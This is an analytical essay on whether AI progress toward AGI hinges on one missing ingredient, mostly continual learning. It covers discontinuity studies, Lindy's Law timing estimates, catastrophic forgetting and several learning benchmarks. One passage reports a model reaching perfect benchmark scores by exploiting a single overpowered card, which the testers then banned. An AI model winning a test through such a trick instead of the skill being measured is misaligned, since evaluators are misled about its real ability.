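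Even if both premises were sound, the third would still be too strong, because someone can name the wrong piece while another piece is missing. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that one missing piece would produce a leap in AI, and that 10 of those 50 percentage points belong to ingredient X. If X arrives and very little happens, those 10 points are ruled out, and the chance that some other piece would produce a leap is 40 out of the remaining 90, or about 44%.

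In early aviation, the engineers who were waiting only for a better engine were wrong, but control was arguably a missing piece. A sceptic in 1900 who concluded from their mistake that no single advance could transform flight would have been proved wrong a few years later.

Doubts about sudden leaps in progress need to rest on evidence about such leaps, and AI Impacts has collected the most. Its researchers looked for inventions that people thought had brought sudden progress, chose measures of that progress, and compared each new record with the previous trend. In their example, a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has gained 200 in five years, which would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so it is 95 years ahead of the trend.

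A study of 38 trends found ten events that clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead of its earlier pace. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. About 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps, and these accounted for 14% of all progress. In AI, neither AlexNet nor chess program ratings between 1984 and 2018 showed a jump of even ten years.

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its figures are roughly an upper limit for technology in general. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history. He judged that 12 of them had seen a big jump, and guessed that about 4, or 8%, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. AI Impacts found a large, clear jump in 32% of its trends. The two studies count different things, but the gap suggests how much the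 choice of cases matters. Sempere's estimate is limited by his reliance on Wikipedia entries and his own judgment for most of the work.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend people expected. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about five times as heavy as any ship before it. If ships had been growing at a steady percentage rate, it was some 400 years ahead of the trend. If their growth was accelerating, as figures for British warships suggest, it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

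For aviation, it matters more that AI Impacts doesn't count a first step up from zero as a jump. Its records for flight airspeed start with the Wrights in 1903, and the only jump equal to more than ten years of progress came in 1956. Sempere's looser method did count aviation as a jump.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes how steady improvement can produce a sudden jump. The Wrights' first aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. Aeroplanes then got faster every year, but at first none could carry enough fuel to cross the Atlantic. The first nonstop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record liner, so sixteen years of gradual gains in speed entered the transatlantic record in a single day.

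A forecaster in 1910 who said that aeroplanes needed only more range to beat ships across the Atlantic would have been right. Grace thinks people could have foreseen a similar jump from missiles. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to reach roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it was bound to be far faster than any aircraft. Both jumps depended on complementary parts, and anyone could measure how far one of them lagged.

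Experts who are wrong about a limit sometimes fail to foresee a large advance. Physicists thought theory ruled out superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, above about 30 kelvin. In 1987 researchers found one that worked above 90 kelvin, a jump that AI Impacts counts as 140 years of progress at the previous rate.

Someone who thinks intelligence depends on one simple algorithm might expect its discovery to be a surprise of this kind. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have stayed rare. That is a fair reason to give any particular leap a low starting probability. It differs from the reason in the third premise, because it would apply equally if every past forecaster had named the right ingredient.

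### How long a missing piece takes to arrive

People who think artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) is far away often argue that language models can't become AGI and that it therefore needs a new paradigm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Alexander granted for the sake of argument that AGI needs an advance as big as the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, but denied that such an advance must be far away.

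Alexander applies a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, by which things tend to last about as long again as they already have, to the nine years since researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. The rule follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between two breakthroughs. On that assumption, there is a 50% chance that at least half of the gap has passed, which would leave nine years or less, and a 25% chance that at least three-quarters has passed, which would leave three years or less. In general, if *t* years have passed, the chance of a breakthrough within the next *s* years is *s*/(*t* + *s*).

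| Years from 2026 | Chance of an advance as big as the transformer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 27 | 75% |
| 81 | 90% |

The median wait for an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, is 16 years, and there is a 25% chance of one within about five. He points out that this is roughly when people who think language models will be enough expect AGI to arrive.

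The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next advance like the transformer is more than 27 years away, so it hardly shows that a new paradigm is close. But Alexander uses it only to argue that nobody can safely rule one out in the next few years, and a 25% chance of one arriving in that time is enough to support that.

The weak point is the assumption that 2026 is a random moment in the gap, because people don't ask about the next paradigm at random times. They may ask just after a big success, when the gap has only begun, or when progress seems to be slowing and researchers are already looking for alternatives. Researchers may also take several years to recognise a breakthrough, so somebody may already have published the next one.

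Alexander's list of milestones allows a rough check of the rule. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, the rule would have given a median wait of nine more years for the next milestone. Deep learning arrived 34 years later. In 2016, six years after deep learning, the rule would have given a median of six more years, and the transformer arrived the next year. Under the rule, the chance of a wait at least as long as the first was about 21%, and the chance of one as short as the second was about 14%. Neither result refutes the rule, since it predicts a very wide range of waits, but they show how little it narrows down the timing.

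Another method assumes that breakthroughs arrive at a constant average rate, estimated from past gaps. Seven years separated deep learning from the transformer. At that rate, the chance of another breakthrough within three years is 35%, which supports Alexander's case better than his own figure does. But 43 years separated the multi-layer perceptron from deep learning. At that rate, the chance of an equally large advance within five years is 11%, less than half of Alexander's estimate. Estimates based on a single gap are very unreliable, and Alexander's is based on a single gap that has not yet ended.

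A bigger gap in the argument is that it estimates when the next paradigm of a given size will arrive, and that might not be the one AGI needs. Lenat supplied two missing ingredients before he settled on common sense, and each time the program got further and then stopped again. If there is an even chance that the next breakthrough is the right one, a 25% chance of a breakthrough within three years becomes about a 13% chance of the right one. The chance of reaching AGI in that time would be lower still if it needs several breakthroughs.

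Alexander also considers the objection that researchers may have made the easy discoveries already. He replies that the number of researchers usually grows fast enough to keep the time between advances roughly constant, and that in AI it has grown unusually fast. AI systems have also begun to help with the research, which did not happen in any of the historical cases. He therefore treats Lindy's Law as an upper limit on the wait. This seems reasonable if more researchers and experiments would find the missing piece, but less so if it depends on an idea that nobody is looking for.

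The other objection is that a new paradigm takes time to become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. Some earlier inventions took years for other reasons. Westinghouse's engineers spent two years redesigning Tesla's motor, and it took five years to get from Haber's patent to the first ammonia factory. If a new AI paradigm needed two years of such work, it would have to arrive within one year to be useful within three, which has a 10% chance under the formula.

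Alexander also thinks the wait might not matter. Laboratories have little reason to risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better. If the models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try the proposals they already have, and then he expects progress to resume where it left off.

In lithography, engineers kept getting past the supposed limits of the established method, which is a good reason to distrust forecasts that language models are about to stall. But the alternatives were not ready when people expected to need them. Companies had been investing in X-ray and electron-beam machines since before 1970, yet in 1994 X-ray machines still lacked sturdy masks and affordable radiation sources. Engineers had designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 an X-ray machine had to print features of about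 0.1 microns to be worth buying. A neglected AI method would likewise have to catch up with language models, which have had far more money and engineering behind them, and it might need supporting parts that nobody has yet had a reason to build.

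## Continual learning as the ingredient named today

Many people who think AI is missing one ingredient now say it is continual learning, the ability to make lasting improvements from experience after deployment without losing earlier skills. A new employee who learns on Monday how the firm likes its reports still knows on Friday, but a language model will usually need to be told again unless someone has saved the instruction where the model can access it.

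### What a model keeps

A language model stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the others. Training changes the weights, but Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze them when they release a model, so telling the model that it did a good job doesn't change them.

A model can still improve during a conversation, because it reads the text so far, called its *context*, before each reply. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes writing essays with a model whose suggestions for the first four paragraphs are all bad. After he rewrites a paragraph and shows the model the result, its next suggestion can be good. But by the end of the session, the model has lost this sense of his style.

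Developers carry some information over by storing notes from earlier chats in a database or by letting the model write its own files. In a long job, the software also replaces older text with a summary. This step, called *compaction*, loses some information. Patel found that a coding assistant would undo an improvement they had worked hard on together because the summary left out the reason for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a partial remedy, in which the model keeps running notes and can search the earlier text when the notes lack something.

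Finally, developers can train the model further and release a new version. An article in Transformer says this means retraining it on everything it already knew plus the new material. A reader objected that developers can continue training an existing model and mix in only some of the old material. The reader seems to be right, since the article also describes this as a common workaround.

### Why new lessons erase old ones

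The old material has to be included because of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old skills when training changes its weights to fit something new. This can happen even in a network with only two weights.

Suppose the network multiplies each of two inputs by its weight and adds the results, and both weights are 1. It has learned task A, which is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1. Task B is to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training on B alone raises the first weight to 3 but leaves the second at 1, because the second weight is multiplied by 0 and doesn't affect the answer. The network now gets B right but answers 4 on task A. Weights of 3 and −1 would have handled both tasks, and training on A and B together finds them.

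Researchers first saw this forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models forget more. The brain seems to avoid the problem partly by dividing the work between two regions. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in fairly separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes slowly.

One popular workaround, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small extra set. An article in Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle manual. Google researchers have gone further with Nested Learning, a design in which some layers change quickly and others slowly. Their test models had at most 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of what leading models are thought to have.

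Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the Google design probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". He thinks a system that learned as people do would also have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was facing. On his account, preventing forgetting is only one of several ingredients of continual learning.

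### Patel's two forecasts

Patel formed his view over more than a hundred hours of trying to get language models to help with his podcast. He rated them 5 out of 10 at jobs like tidying transcripts and choosing clips. His human editors had started out imperfect too, but they noticed small things and got better.

He claimed that models can't build up experience in this way. If progress had stopped in June 2025, he thought, AI would have replaced less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He expected solving continual learning to cause "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models", because copies working in every kind of job could pool what they learned. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

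Patel mostly describes what won't produce continual learning. He compares writing better instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student a page of notes. No student would learn to play this way. But playing the saxophone depends on trained muscles and breath, which text can't pass on, while a firm's preferences about reports are much easier to write down. Patel makes an exception for software engineering, where most of the work is already text.

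Patel also expected a "broken early version" to come first, which is hard to reconcile with a discontinuity. In a second essay six months later, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he settled on gradual progress. He predicted that laboratories would release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He thought the first company to make headway would not get far ahead of its competitors, who would see how the feature worked and copy it. He also expected diminishing returns, because after a thousand AI consultants have learned from their jobs, the next thousand have less left to discover.

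In the December essay, Patel predicts that continual learning won't be enough. He notes that AI had already acquired abilities that people once thought sufficient for AGI, including general understanding and reasoning. He expects that by 2030 he will be saying that continual learning has progressed a lot, but that AI also needs "X, Y, and Z". Over those six months, he continued to identify continual learning as the missing piece but mostly stopped predicting that it would bring a leap.

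### Sutton, Javed and the DeepSeek transcript

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. In an October 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says nobody used to need the phrase "continual learning", because all learning is continual.

Sutton thinks more is missing than Patel does, and says language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence. Sutton is also much stricter about how to supply the rest, wanting agents to learn from their own experience and calling training on artificial data "a big mistake". This view rests on what Sutton calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations always need updating. This is a good argument that agents must keep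 updating something, but that could be a file of notes, so the argument doesn't by itself show that the weights have to change.

Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units so the network can keep learning. The company's stated goal, given without a date, is a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and stays coherent on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

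The boldest claim about what continual learning would bring appears in a transcript attributed to Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. According to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026), a Chinese newspaper obtained a record of an investor meeting in May 2026, and an institution involved in the investment found it credible. DeepSeek has not confirmed it. The English version comes from an automatic transcription that may contain errors, so its exact wording deserves little weight.

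In Momentum Works' version of the meeting, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), Liang says that today's agents are limited because they can't learn continually. "Solve continual learning first and general intelligence follows easily," he says. He says little about how to solve it, only that many technologies may be involved and that nobody has made one work yet.

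Liang also says that AGI "is made up of many things" and will arrive without a critical point. He puts continual learning first because it would greatly speed up DeepSeek's own research, which makes these views easier to reconcile. On that reading, continual learning would help DeepSeek's researchers build the remaining parts of AGI, rather than being the last missing part. Lenat had hoped for similar help from Cyc.

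Liang says that few people at DeepSeek were working on continual learning, which he thinks needs ideas more than computers, and that half of the core researchers were labelling data.

### A board game played ten times

Earthborne Rangers is a card-based board game in which the player explores a wilderness. Epoch AI chose it to test learning because it needs little spatial reasoning and is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised it. The test, EBR-bench, covers the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced person two to four hours, and has 21 objectives.

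The models get the rulebook and a folder for notes. They are told that only their last playthroughs count, so they can use the earlier ones to experiment. Their weights stay fixed throughout, so specific details can carry over only in the notes or in the summaries that replace older text.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. Scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's 20 objectives. Newer models did better than older ones only because they started higher.

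The models' mistakes suggest that memory wasn't the only problem. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to damage and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than 8 rounds, because they chased objectives without first dealing with threats. They also tried few different decks, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they gained between 2 and 3.5 objectives. Even with good notes in front of them, they still played badly. (A later, more detailed guide helped more.)

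Models improved quickly after July. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better measure of learning, which is a model's best score in the last two of ten playthroughs minus its best score when it gets only two. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining 5 objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models were gaining 2 or 3.

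In an October update, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen report that GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wants to measure learning in general, not whether a model finds a single trick. It says that leading models now score above the median person on average, but the comparison group was only 13 people, recruited through the staff's contacts.

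Outside auditors thought that the test might measure continual learning but that its set-up held models back. They suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly because the notes filled up with contradictions and anecdotes. Epoch AI refused because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. That seems reasonable for predicting how a model will behave out of the box, but the July result therefore didn't show what models could have learned with better software around them.

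### Measuring learning apart from ability

A strong model can score well without learning anything, and a weak one can learn a lot and still score badly. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every problem. They then calculate

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

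If a system scores 0.40 starting afresh and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1, it has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%.

The benchmark contains six series of related problems. In one, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar shop database with obscure labels, where some prices are in dollars and others in cents. It scores higher if it needs fewer searches, so working out the labels early helps it on later questions. The database's organisation changes halfway through, and the system has to detect that some of what it learned is out of date.

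The simplest approach was to keep the whole history in the context. The researchers compared it with memory tools: a notepad that the model edits; Mem0, a program that picks out and retrieves relevant memories; and ACE, a program that maintains a playbook.

| Model | Memory | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
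| GPT-5.4 | Whole history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole history | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history beats dedicated memory systems, but their figures don't fully support this. With the same model, Mem0 did as well as the whole history, and Gemini did slightly better with the notepad than with the whole history. None of these systems captured much more than a quarter of the possible improvement.

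Gains also varied widely around the average. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, gained 65% in forecasting furniture sales, while no system learned much from a series of medical studies, where correlations seem to have misled them. Systems often kept an early belief even after feedback showed it was wrong. GPT-5.4 with its whole history gained almost nothing on the first problem after each change in the task, so it was adapting to the latest conditions but carrying little over from earlier ones.

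The researchers didn't test any method that updates a model's weights, so their results don't show whether Sutton's approach would do better. They also haven't published a human score, so we can't tell how far 25% falls short of a person's performance. In late November 2026, the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed only the original 12 systems, none with a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4. Scores on the board game rose so much between July and October that these figures are probably out of date.

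The surrounding software made a large difference in a third test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar environments where it has to pick up new skills. The programmer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The weights were the same. The better result also cost less, $19,000 instead of $26,000, presumably because the model didn't have to repeat earlier reasoning.

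### Could notes and retraining be enough?

Some researchers doubt that continual learning needs a breakthrough. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted by Transformer, thinks scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked.

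The largest context windows already hold about 2 million tokens, or 25 novels, according to Transformer. Someone who read and wrote 10,000 words a day would take about seven months to fill one. But a model that runs programs and reads their output would fill it much faster, and having a text in context doesn't guarantee that the model will use it well, as the database problems showed.

Frequent retraining is another possibility. One of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario replied to Patel that developers could add a round of training every week, and eventually every day, using more and more data from real jobs. According to a reply to the December essay, thousands of copies could gather experience at once, so together they might learn a new job faster than a person even if AI needed a thousand times as much data. The reply notes that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody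 can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. It also wouldn't help much with learning one small firm's preferences, because only that firm can provide the feedback.

Patel's critics also disagree with him about timing. The *AI 2027* author gave even odds of flexible learning by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. Patel found it very implausible that an automated researcher could discover how to learn when it lacked a child's basic learning abilities. His objection looks weaker now. Claude has since helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis. Williams reported that independent mathematicians have verified the proof, and nothing suggests that Claude's weights were changing as it worked. Not learning on the job may limit models, but it doesn't stop them from contributing to original research.

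The opposite forecast has done badly so far. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that somebody would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In May, Liang said that nobody had a method that worked, and in June Asawa and colleagues still called it an open problem. Models have become much better at using notes since then. That counts toward solving continual learning if the original claim meant that models lacked the ability to improve with practice, which better notes are supplying, but not if it meant that they lacked weights that change with experience, since notes are a way of doing without such weights.

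### Other candidates for the missing piece

LeCun still names a different ingredient, *world models*, which predict how a situation will change and what an action would do to it. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, has long argued for program search, in which a neural network guides the search for a short program that explains a handful of examples. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he called very fundamental. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists continual learning as one of six problems, alongside planning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability.

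AI could lack everything these people name, but at most one of those things can be the *single* missing ingredient, both necessary and decisive. If adding continual learning alone would be enough, AI doesn't need a separate world model. If it needs both, adding only one won't be enough. If either would be enough, neither is necessary.

Some of the candidates may overlap. A system that learned continually from cameras might also build a world model, and one that generalized well would need less experience to learn a job. But LeCun and Liang do disagree about world models. LeCun thinks AI won't reach human level without them. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Liang called them "irrelevant" to reaching higher levels of intelligence, and that he expects self-improving AI to deal with the physical world later.

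### What would still be missing

Released models lack continual learning in the sense that their weights are frozen. How badly this limits them depends on how much they can learn from notes and context. Models have shown a real weakness in tests of this ability, but it shrank within months.

Continual learning would also leave other weaknesses in place. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who agreed with much of Patel's first essay, replied that the lack of continual learning was not the main limit for most useful tasks. AI agents at the time failed at programming jobs that take a person three hours, which he attributed to poor planning and confusion. Models have since become far better at such jobs without continual learning, which supports his diagnosis.

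Epoch AI's November 2026 study of six recent models on tasks from its own work supports the same conclusion. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff on any task. In research, the models tended to stick with their first attempt, reuse existing ideas, and have trouble telling which findings mattered. They also rated their own output above better work by people. Part of the shortfall could still come from a lack of learning on the job, since Epoch AI's employees have had months or years to absorb what their colleagues expect. Giving a model a year of the group's past drafts and corrections would show how much of the shortfall this explains.

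Poor judgment would be especially harmful in a system that learns by itself. Greenblatt thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing when something has gone well or badly and adjusting, and that AI is worse than people both at judging its own results and at learning a lot from each one. He expects both to improve gradually. Until they do, a model that rates its own work above better work will learn the wrong lessons, and if those lessons change its weights, they will be harder to find and remove than a bad line in a file of notes. Judgment and learning seem to make each other more useful. The board game results fit this, since the same note-taking system that didn't help July's models helped October's models achieve several more objectives.

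### Testing the promised payoff

Patel's example of an AI video editor that learns for six months would make a good experiment. A company could give the same feedback to a human editor, an AI that learns, and an identical AI that loses its memory every evening. Other firms would have to repeat this in many kinds of work, because editing may depend more on personal taste than most jobs.

If the learning AI did much better than the wiped one and matched the human in most jobs, Patel's first forecast would be right about the payoff from continual learning. If it did better but firms still needed the human, continual learning would have been a missing piece but not the only one, as his second essay expects. If the wiped AI did nearly as well as the learning one when given good instructions, the lack of continual learning would never have mattered much.

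A discontinuity should also be visible outside such experiments. In the year or two after a model first learns on the job about as well as a person, the share of work that firms give to AI should rise far above its earlier trend, and it should rise much less for equally capable models that can't learn on the job. The forecasters need to define that threshold beforehand. Otherwise, anyone disappointed by the result can say the learning isn't good enough yet, just as Cyc's supporters could always ask for more knowledge.

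Liang's version needs a different test because he expects continual learning to help by speeding up research. A laboratory that had solved it should develop each new generation of models faster than rivals with similar staff and computers. The clearest evidence against all the advocates would be if models with frozen weights and ordinary notes took over most white-collar jobs before continual learning was solved.
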